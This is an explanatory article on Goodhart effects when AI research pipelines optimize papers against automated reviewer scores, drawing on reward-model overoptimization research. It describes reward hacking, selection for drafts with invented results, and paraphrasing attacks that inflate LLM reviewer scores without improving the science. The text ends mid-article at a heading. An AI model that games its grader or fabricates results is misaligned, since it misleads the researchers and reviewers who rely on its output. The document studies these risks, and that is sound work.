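# Goodhart effects when generated research papers are optimized against an automated reviewer's score

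## How research pipelines use automated reviewer scores

Several research groups have built AI systems that carry out a whole research project, from the first idea through code and experiments to a finished manuscript. These systems can produce more papers than anyone has time to read, so their developers usually add an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a manuscript and returns a referee's report with an overall rating. The system can use this rating, the reviewer score, to choose which draft to keep, to decide whether to revise again, or as the reward in training the model that writes. All of these uses optimize papers for the score, and with enough optimization the score may keep rising while the papers stop improving or get worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart stated in a 1975 paper on monetary policy: a statistical regularity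 tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

The reviewer score is meant to measure a paper's quality, which covers whether its claims are correct, supported, new, important and clearly presented. Quality can't be measured directly from a manuscript, so the score is a proxy for it. Correctness, meaning that the claims are true and the authors obtained the results they report, is easier to pin down because a person with the code, data, logs or proofs can check it. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the score weakens its link to quality. Overoptimization is the worse case, in which quality falls as the score continues to rise.

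### What an automated reviewer reads and returns

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system for machine learning research that includes an automated reviewer. The reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and receives the manuscript PDF and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It returns a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, numerical scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and confidence, and an overall score from 1 to 10. The system generates five such reviews independently. In a further call, the model acts as area chair, the senior referee who settles a conference decision, and merges the five reviews into one verdict. Because the manuscript is the only part of the research the reviewer sees, it cannot distinguish a table of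 invented numbers from a table of measured ones if the text is the same.

Developers test such a reviewer on papers that have already been accepted or rejected. Lu and colleagues used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because rejecting every paper would have matched the conference's decisions on 65% of the older submissions, as often as the automated reviewer did. Balanced accuracy is more informative. It averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a coin flip scores about 50%. Lu and colleagues took their human benchmark from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, whose organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees.

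| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepts | Share of accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

o4-mini's training data end before the 2025 papers appeared, so it cannot have memorized their outcomes. The drop from 69% to 66% suggests that memorization helped only a little on the older papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs about as well as people, with the caveat that the two conferences draw different submissions. The averages match, but the human committees erred toward strictness, while the automated reviewer errs toward leniency and accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. A system that writes papers to pass this reviewer therefore has fair odds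 with a weak paper even before any tuning.

Other tests compare ratings instead of verdicts. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how close each reviewer's score came to the mean human score on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer (0.882, where 1 is perfect agreement) than a human reviewer held out for comparison (0.835), while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) did somewhat worse than the human. This measure favors reviewers whose ratings stay near the average. Ranking papers is harder, and Sonnet 4.6 scored a random accepted paper higher than a random rejected one about 71% of the time.

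### What pipelines do with the score

The simplest use of a reviewer score is selection. In best-of-n selection, a system produces n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *APRES* (2026), a system for revising papers, does this with successive drafts. It aims to improve a paper's future impact, which nobody can observe at the time of writing, so it optimizes a language model's score, averaged over the items of a rubric, as a surrogate. The system rewrites the text, scores the new version and carries the best-scoring version so far into the next round, under instructions not to change the experimental results. Other pipelines select differently. When the team behind The AI Scientist submitted papers to a workshop with human referees, people filtered the papers by fit with the workshop's topic, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and formatting.

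A revision loop uses the review's comments as well as its score. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer rates the first full draft. If the score falls below an acceptance threshold, such as 8, the system plans a response to the objections, a coding agent runs the extra experiments, and the reviewer scores the updated manuscript. *HLER* (2026), a pipeline for empirical economics, uses a similar loop. Over 12 completed runs, its mean score rose from 4.8 for first drafts to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 at the end, mostly within two or three rounds. Scores rose by 2.1 points for clarity, 1.4 for the credibility of the causal argument, and only 0.3 for novelty. In 10 of the 12 runs, the first review included a request for more robustness checks.

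*HLER* interprets the ratings as showing that the loop improves exposition and robustness but leaves the underlying contribution about the same. That is plausible, but the same reviewer requested and graded the changes. A loop that only satisfied the reviewer where changes to the text could do so might well produce the same pattern of ratings, so we cannot tell from the ratings alone which of the two happened.

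Training on reviewer scores changes the writing model itself, not just one paper. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), CycleResearcher trains one model to imitate human evaluation scores and uses its output as the reward for a second model that generates manuscripts.

Developers also use the score to report their systems' progress. Lu and colleagues had The AI Scientist write papers with a series of underlying models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and plotted the automated reviewer's scores against the models' release dates. Scores rose with newer models, with release date accounting for about half of the variation, and also with the computing budget per paper. The team infers that paper quality improves as models improve, with quality measured by the automated reviewer's rating. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that led the work, calls the trend "a clear scaling law".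 Human referees assessed only three manuscripts, all at one workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. One averaged 6.33, enough for acceptance, but the team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main ICLR conference.

Better models can be expected to write better papers, and the reviewer in this pipeline scores only finished manuscripts, so the trend does not reflect the most direct kind of tuning to the score. However, the team validated the reviewer on human-written papers and then applied it to machine-generated ones, which have their own typical faults, such as wrong implementations and inaccurate citations. It is therefore uncertain how much improvement in quality a one-point rise represents.

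*FARS* (2026) uses an automated reviewer's score to compare systems. It ran the public papers of several research pipelines through one outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and reports a mean of 5.00 out of 10 for its own 165 papers, against 4.13 for the next best system and 2.74 across all 110 papers from other systems. Only 1.8% of its papers reached 6, the tool's acceptance threshold. It also acknowledges that the reviewer is a proxy with its own biases. A score used only for comparison can still come under optimization pressure, though more slowly than one used as a reward, because developers who keep whichever changes raise their system's score are optimizing it by hand.

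### How good the reviewers are now

Current models write very good reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 reviews that well-paid experts wrote for 124 draft papers by university faculty with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged the pairs blind, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. However, the study compared the text of reviews and did not test numerical ratings, and the experts were told not to dwell on whether a paper met a journal's standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether papers got better when authors followed the advice. Their result still supports expecting that a revision loop can pass on sound criticism, so some of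 the rise in score may reflect real improvement in the papers.

Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared models' scores with the recorded judgments on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences and found that a single model agrees with human reviewers as well as another human does. Models are weaker at detecting errors. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and then the same articles with one methodological or statistical flaw planted in each. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17.0%. The models also differed in how often they recommended major revision or rejection for the original articles, from 17.5% to 100% of the time.

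A score used to choose between drafts also has to be repeatable. According to Voss's (2026) news report *56.5% Score Drift*, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, returned the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, and two others did so for only about a third. However, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of the papers, depending on the model. Voss treats the variation as a basic failure, which seems harsh given how often two human committees disagree on the same task. But it does matter for selection, because two drafts of one paper may differ by less than a point in merit, and keeping the higher-scoring draft then partly rewards luck.

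A reviewer model's consistency across repeated runs can also be misleading. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, GPT-6-Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Astra's perfect consistency on the later hurdles came partly from failing every submission. A model can also have stable preferences that other models don't share. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet, when asked for a rating alone, changed its rating on a second review of the same paper in only 6% of cases, yet the rank correlation between different models' ratings of the 150 papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Averaging repeated reviews from one model reduces random variation but leaves its preferences in place, so a system that optimizes against the score can still exploit them.

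### Agreement on papers that nobody tuned

The comparisons with human ratings and decisions all check whether an automated reviewer's judgments track those of people on papers whose authors, with few exceptions, did not have that reviewer in mind. High agreement on such papers does not show that the reviewer would still agree with people once a system has written or revised papers to raise that reviewer's score.

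Suppose an automated reviewer gives an extra point to any paper with a thorough ablation study, a set of experiments that remove one component of a method at a time. Among papers written by people, the point tends to go to better work, because ablations take effort and careful authors are more likely to run them. The extra point would therefore improve the reviewer's agreement with human decisions. But a pipeline optimized against the score can add ablations to every paper, including those with a mistaken central claim, or add a table of fabricated results. The reviewer would still pass the original test against human decisions, but the point would no longer indicate quality in this pipeline's papers. *Style over Substance?* makes a narrower version of this argument about its own figures, noting that agreement with human evaluations does not rule out systematic linguistic biases.

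It matters which reviewer supplies the evidence. A guiding reviewer's scores or comments steer selection, revision or training. A held-out reviewer only evaluates, and the writing system never sees its output. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) used both. A reviewer inside the pipeline, with access to the research records, read the first drafts of five projects and gave them 5.0 for verifiability. Two outside models, working from the final PDFs and web search, gave the same projects 4.3 and 2.8 for verifiability from the paper alone. A Goodhart effect could produce such a gap, but so could the other differences between the reviews, since the inside reviewer was a different model, had the records and judged earlier versions.

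A held-out reviewer is also less independent than it looks if it is another language model. Mueller found that models from different families make scoring errors that are two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, so a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. Together, the eight models still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. If a pipeline's papers exploit a blind spot that the guiding and held-out reviewers share, both scores rise.

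The final check is a gold measure, the best available measurement of the target, such as expert judgment or an audit of code and results. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), a system for bioinformatics papers, reports an average gain of 17.96 points out of 100 on its automated scorer over five case studies, and a human reviewer rated the resulting manuscripts at 7.0 out of 10. That rating measures the quality of the finished papers, but not how much they improved. The same reviewer would also have to rate the first drafts, without knowing which versions were which, to show how much of the 18-point gain was real. Experts also disagree with each other, and one of the two NeurIPS committees rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. An audit is a stronger gold measure of correctness because someone reruns the code or traces each reported number back to a log, which neither a human nor an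 automated reviewer can do with only the manuscript.

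## What reward-model research predicts

When a pipeline keeps the best-scoring of several drafts, the effect on quality depends on how score and quality vary together. The simplest assumption is that both are normally distributed and that average quality rises linearly with score. If their correlation is 0.57, drafts that score one standard deviation above the mean are, on average, 0.57 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

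The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best-scoring of eight drafts raises the score by that much. Quality rises only 0.57 times as much, or 0.81 standard deviations, because the winning score reflects luck and the reviewer's tastes as well as merit. With 64 drafts, the gains are about 2.34 and 1.34. The gap between the two gains grows from 0.61 to 1.00, but quality would keep rising, more and more slowly, as drafts were added.

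Selecting on any imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error, an effect that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The shortfall looks worse in the reviewer's points. If the score is quality plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.57 between score and quality means that quality accounts for about a third of the variance in scores (0.57² = 0.32), so a draft that scores one point higher is on average about a third of a point better.

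Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality among the drafts that survive it. Within the top 5% by score, the correlation is only about 0.25, because the scores there hardly differ. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, proved that when goal and error are jointly normal, this correlation goes to zero as the cutoff rises, even while the goal keeps growing, a case they call benign. Conference data show something similar. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three language models all rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those accepted as talks.

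### How strong is the correlation?

The 0.57 figure is an assumption, since nobody can measure quality directly. It is close to the correlation between two human committees' scores. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.575 between the two committees' mean initial scores in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives 0.55 for a similar experiment in 2014. If each committee measured quality with independent error, its scores would correlate with quality at about 0.76 (the square root of 0.575), more strongly than with the other committee's scores.

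Automated reviewers vary widely in how well their scores match human scores. On 50 ICLR papers in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores correlated at 0.62 with the mean human score and another's at about zero. The correlation can also shrink when the papers are more alike. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), ratings from the AI Reviewer system correlated with human ratings at 0.33 to 0.54 across three conferences. When accepted and rejected papers were analyzed separately, four of the six correlations were about 0.3 or lower and one was zero.

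Best-of-n selection compares drafts of the same paper, which are more alike than drafts of different papers, so an automated reviewer's overall correlation with quality can overstate how well it picks the best draft. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this gap for chatbot answers. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts draw good answers from every model and others draw poor ones, so a judge can reach a respectable overall correlation by detecting that difference, even if it can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Choosing the answer GPT-5 rated highest captured 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

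If drafts of a paper behave like chatbot answers, a correlation of 0.27 is more realistic. Best-of-8 selection then improves quality by 0.38 standard deviations instead of 0.81. These standard deviations describe variation among drafts of one paper, which is probably smaller than variation among papers in general.

### When the reviewer rewards a flaw

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to a draft's quality. Now suppose that 5% of drafts contain invented results, which add 1.5 standard deviations to the score because a reviewer who sees only the manuscript mistakes them for strong findings. Suppose also that each of these drafts has a quality of −3, and that the other 95% are as before, with a correlation of 0.57. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured, and only an audit can establish how often a real pipeline invents results.

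| Drafts generated | Mean score of the winner | Chance that the winner contains invented results | Mean quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 5% | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 13% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% | 0.07 |
| 16 | 1.99 | 28% | −0.10 |
| 64 | 2.68 | 49% | −0.73 |

As the number of drafts increases, the quality of the highest-scoring draft rises at first, because selecting by score picks out better drafts from among the honest ones. Quality peaks at around four drafts and then falls, and by 64 drafts the highest-scoring one is much worse on average than a draft picked at random. The score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

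The fall comes from the top end of the score distribution. Fewer than 2% of drafts with a score of 0 contain invented results. The share is one half at a score of 2.7 and 87% at 4, because drafts without invented results almost never score that high. As a pipeline generates more drafts, the highest score rises, and the draft that receives it is more likely to be one of the 5% with invented results. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between measure and goal at ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. A validation study on papers without invented results would still find a correlation of 0.57.

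The number of drafts at which mean quality starts to fall depends on how bad the flaw is. If drafts with invented results counted as −1, mean quality would peak at about 0.47 with 8 to 16 drafts and would still be 0.24 with 64. It would eventually turn negative, because with enough drafts the highest-scoring one almost always contains invented results.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

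The best-known measurements of such a rise and fall come from reward models. To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then optimize the chatbot to score highly on it. That score is a proxy for human preference, much as a reviewer's score is a proxy for a paper's quality.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized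 a language model against each proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model. This design avoids the expense of human judges, but it defines the true quality of an answer as the output of another network.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized system's outputs have moved from those of the original system. It is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's probability under that system divided by its probability under the original. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and 1 nat (the unit used with natural logarithms) if the optimized system is typically about 2.7 times as likely as the original to produce the outputs it gives.

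For best-of-n selection no sampling is necessary, because the divergence follows from n alone: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000, so even a huge number of candidates moves the output distribution only modestly. Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves like a distance. With R as the gain in gold score over the original system, they found:

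- for best-of-n selection, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs at the start, and β sets how strong the later decline is. Both depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is more gradual. The team chose these forms by trying several. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

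As the proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly and the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the language model under optimization had 6 billion parameters, it started out better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Because only two sizes were compared, this is weak evidence that more capable writers don't exploit a proxy sooner.

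Researchers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward in reinforcement learning to keep the system close to where it started. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it carries over to papers, an instruction to keep revisions close to the original draft would protect quality no better than fewer rounds of revision.

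KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n selection to produce the same effect. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score. That plot is more useful for research on paper-writing systems, where the rise in reviewer score is often known but the KL divergence almost never is.

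Gao and colleagues also used the distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpret their curves. Under the normal assumption, if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. Instead the gold score fell, which they attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimization pushed the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

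### Later work on the same curves

Quality can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train a language model straight from people's choices between answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of them on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. They approximated true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the allowed KL divergence grew. When the limits on divergence were loose, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest held up better and showed little or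 no decline under one of the three algorithms.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n selection, fitted them about as well. The evidence for the hump is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact equation describing it.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether a model's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences indicated how good its summaries were. For two of the algorithms there was little or no relationship, and for the third the apparent relationship came entirely from differences in model size. A proxy's accuracy on a fixed set of examples therefore did not predict what would happen under optimization. This is a reason to be cautious about automated reviewers, because their developers validate them the same way.

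In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They modeled optimization as using M pairwise comparisons to pick the best of many responses whose true rewards are normally distributed. They proved that the gain grows at most like the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller. With plentiful data, the limit is √(2·KL) standard deviations. For best-of-64 selection, this is 2.52, a little above the 2.34 that a perfect reviewer would achieve in the worked example.

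Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. As the amount of data, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in gold score closely followed the predicted √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve fit only slightly better than a plain logarithm (0.992 against 0.990, where 1 is perfect), but both fit much better than faster-growing curves. This is discouraging in practice, because this 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%.

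The safe amount of optimization in the earlier curves therefore depends on how much information about the goal has gone into the proxy, so it is not a constant of the method. Under the theorem, optimizing past the safe amount brings no further gain in true reward. Whether the true reward then levels off or falls depends on what the proxy gets wrong, which the theorem does not cover.

### Rare but enormous errors

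Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, optimizing the proxy can fail to improve the true objective.

If the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty does not prevent a system from reaching an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while almost all its outputs stay the same as before. The system only has to produce outputs with enormous errors in their favor slightly more often, though still very rarely. Such outputs were not all that rare to begin with, so this change adds almost no KL divergence. Selecting outputs that score above a cutoff can fail in a similar way. If error is independent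 of quality and has a much heavier tail, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average for all outputs as the cutoff rises. If error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs instead grows without bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly bell-shaped distributions. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found only modest gains, on outputs so improbable that producing them even 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model. Light-tailed, independent errors should not lead to a decline in quality, yet Gao and colleagues measured one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment were not independent of quality. They also construct a case in which errors are light-tailed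 and average zero at every level of quality, but optimization still brings no lasting gain because only mediocre outputs are subject to error.

The drafts with invented results are another such case. The reviewer's largest errors fall on the worst papers, even though nothing in that example has a heavy tail. For automated reviewers, it may therefore be more useful to ask whether the features that win undeserved points tend to come with bad work. A reviewer may select for fabrication if it overrates implausibly clean results, while overrating elegant figures will waste some selection effort.

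### Three possible shapes

As optimization raises the reviewer score, quality may rise by less, stop rising, or fall. It keeps rising when score and quality are jointly normal, because higher scores still indicate higher quality even though the score is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. It stops rising when the score provides no further information about quality, or when the remaining differences in score are all error. It falls when the highest-scoring papers are mainly ones with a serious flaw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

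The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a result that quality inevitably rises and then declines under a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n selection, choose among outputs without retraining the model. This can't apply to every proxy, since quality never declines when the proxy score and true quality are jointly normal. But it means that a rise in quality under light optimization is not evidence that heavier optimization is safe.

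Distinguishing the shapes requires measuring quality at several levels of optimization. In the table above, mean quality is −0.15 for a single draft and −0.10 for the best of 16. Researchers who compared only those two would conclude that selection made no difference, although quality had risen and fallen again in between. Many evaluations of paper-writing systems are open to this mistake because they compare only a first draft with a final version.

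### What may not carry over to papers

Applying α and β from these experiments to research papers would be a mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that studies of score exploitation differ too much in their tasks, evaluators and measures to support a single law, though they can reveal shared failure modes. Four differences seem most important here.

An automated reviewer is usually a large general-purpose model that follows a prompt, while the proxies of Gao and colleagues were small networks trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Their results on size suggest that a larger reviewer should withstand more optimization. But the formula of Aouad and colleagues can't be applied to a prompted model, which has no M, and prompted judges can fail badly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small open models answer grade-school math problems, judge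 their own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those verdicts. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families and judges with up to 14 billion parameters also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and a panel of three judges that all had to agree still passed 55% of them.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' step-by-step reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it shrank to around 10 percentage points with reasoning switched on. By the same logic, a paper-writing system can fool its reviewer most often when most of its drafts are flawed. Zhou's models were also far smaller than the ones that now review papers, so the size of the effect may not transfer. But flat accuracy with a rising score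 is one of the three shapes, and Zhou found the same pattern under best-of-n selection, without any training.

A reward model returns a continuous number, whereas a reviewer gives a rating from 1 to 10, often in whole points. Because this scale has a maximum, it rules out the strict form of the catastrophic case described by Kwa and colleagues, which requires unbounded rewards. Coarse ratings also produce ties. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on its 100-point scale, two thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties, and the top answer almost always shared its score with another. Choosing among tied drafts is random, which slows both real improvement and exploitation of the reviewer's errors. However, GPT-5 could often distinguish between answers better than its ratings showed. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two answers was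 better, it captured 61% of the possible gain instead of 21%. A pipeline that compares drafts in pairs may therefore optimize much harder than one that rates them singly, even with the same model as reviewer.

Many pipelines, such as *AppliedScientist* (2026), repeatedly revise one manuscript instead of sampling from a changed distribution. The formula for KL divergence under best-of-n selection assumes independent candidates, so it does not apply to successive revisions. Revisions may also raise the score more efficiently than independent drafts, since the writer can use the review to decide what to change. Gao and colleagues caution that a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a system's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

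Editing, unlike selection alone, also introduces what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Adding a feature that usually accompanies good work, such as an ablation study, does not necessarily make the work good. If the writing system understands what the reviewer rewards and deliberately supplies it, the effect becomes adversarial. Gao and colleagues did not study this case because their models were too weak for it, and they expected that their curves might break down once models were strong enough. Current models can take a grader into account when they plan, so that warning now applies.

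Finally, research papers have no agreed equivalent of Gao and colleagues' gold model, which defined the truth exactly. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calculated the reliability of human ratings for 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent ratings, reliability was 0.33 for a single reviewer and 0.66 for the average of the four or so that a paper receives. Even a perfect measure of what the reviewers have in common would correlate with that average at no more than about 0.81. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.18 between pairs of human reviewers across ICLR 2026, while two AI reviewers agreed with each other at 0.49 on a sample of 60 papers.

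Random disagreement among human raters averages out over enough papers, so the shape of the quality curve remains visible. But if the raters share a bias with the automated reviewer, rating more papers does not remove it, and a curve drawn from their ratings could keep rising where an audit of the code and logs would show quality falling.

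## Experiments that change only the wording

One way around the lack of a gold measure is to hold the science fixed. In a presentation-only revision, a language model rewrites a paper's text but leaves its methods, data, results and proofs alone. The research does not improve, so if the reviewer score rises, either the writing has improved or the reviewer has made a mistake. Several groups have run this experiment, mostly on human-written papers, with optimization ranging from a single rewrite to a search through hundreds of versions.

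Experiments that change only the wording won't reproduce the fall in quality that comes from selecting for fabrication, because the writer can't alter the results. They mainly show how far the score can rise while quality stays roughly level.

### One rewrite

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* had a language model rewrite papers once each, given the paper's full source text and an AI review of it. It tested 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers under 24 conditions, which combined four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewer models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

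Some of these rewrites changed more than the wording. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) points out that the prompts did not restrict the model to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged deeper ones. The original study also reports that some rewrites added interpretations with no basis in the experiments. These additions made the papers less accurate, so if their scores also rose, the reviewer was rewarding a loss of quality.

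### Searching for a better abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. In each of five steps, a model usually wrote four new abstracts, and the reviewer model reviewed the paper six times with each one. The new abstract with the highest average score became the starting point for the next step if it beat the current one. Each search therefore tried about 20 abstracts and used about 120 reviews. The team ran three searches per paper, with different instructions to the rewriter, and then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the result.

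The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, half of them written by AI. With the best of the three searches, the average score rose for more than 60% of the papers, and the increase was statistically significant for about 38%. Among that 38%, the mean gain was 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

These two gains leave out every paper on which the search failed. If the other papers' scores had not changed, the mean gain over all 80 papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT, close to the effect of the single rewrite. Chance also contributes, because three attempts per paper at a 5% significance level could produce false successes on up to 15% of papers. One of the three searches allowed the rewriter to exaggerate the paper's contributions, although the most successful one instructed it to stay faithful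 to the paper.

The method worked less well on 20 published articles from *Nature Communications*, for which the team ran only one of the three searches. Scores rose significantly for four articles with Gemini as reviewer and for one with GPT. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that length explains the difference, since the abstract makes up only about 1.5% of these longer articles. They also extended the search from 5 steps to 50 on one conference paper for which the usual search had worked poorly. Its score rose by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 after 5 steps. With only one paper tested, it is unclear how often more search would help.

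Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, also changed only the abstract but searched much harder. In each of 32 steps, a model received the previous eight paraphrases with their scores and wrote eight more. The reviewer scored each new paraphrase eight times, for a total of 2,048 reviews per paper. A filter removed paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning.

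Kaneko compared this search with a baseline that sampled the same number of paraphrases without feedback from the reviewer. For papers in ICLR format, the originals averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the baseline 4.6, while the guided search reached between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases and how much of the paper it saw. Under NeurIPS guidelines, which use a scale from 1 to 6, the originals averaged 2.3, the baseline 2.5 and the guided search between 2.9 and 4.8. Most of the gain therefore required the reviewer's scores.

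Three graduate students compared 64 of the abstracts with the originals and rated how well they kept the meaning, from 0 to 2. The average ratings were 1.7 to 1.8 for the optimized abstracts and 1.5 to 1.8 for ordinary paraphrases, so the search did not raise scores by changing what the abstracts said. For the ICLR papers, Kaneko also compared the model's scores with the real referees' scores and found that the model's started 0.4 points lower and ended roughly one to two points higher. The referees had read the original abstracts and might have rated the optimized ones a little higher, but probably not by that much.

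### Loops over the whole paper

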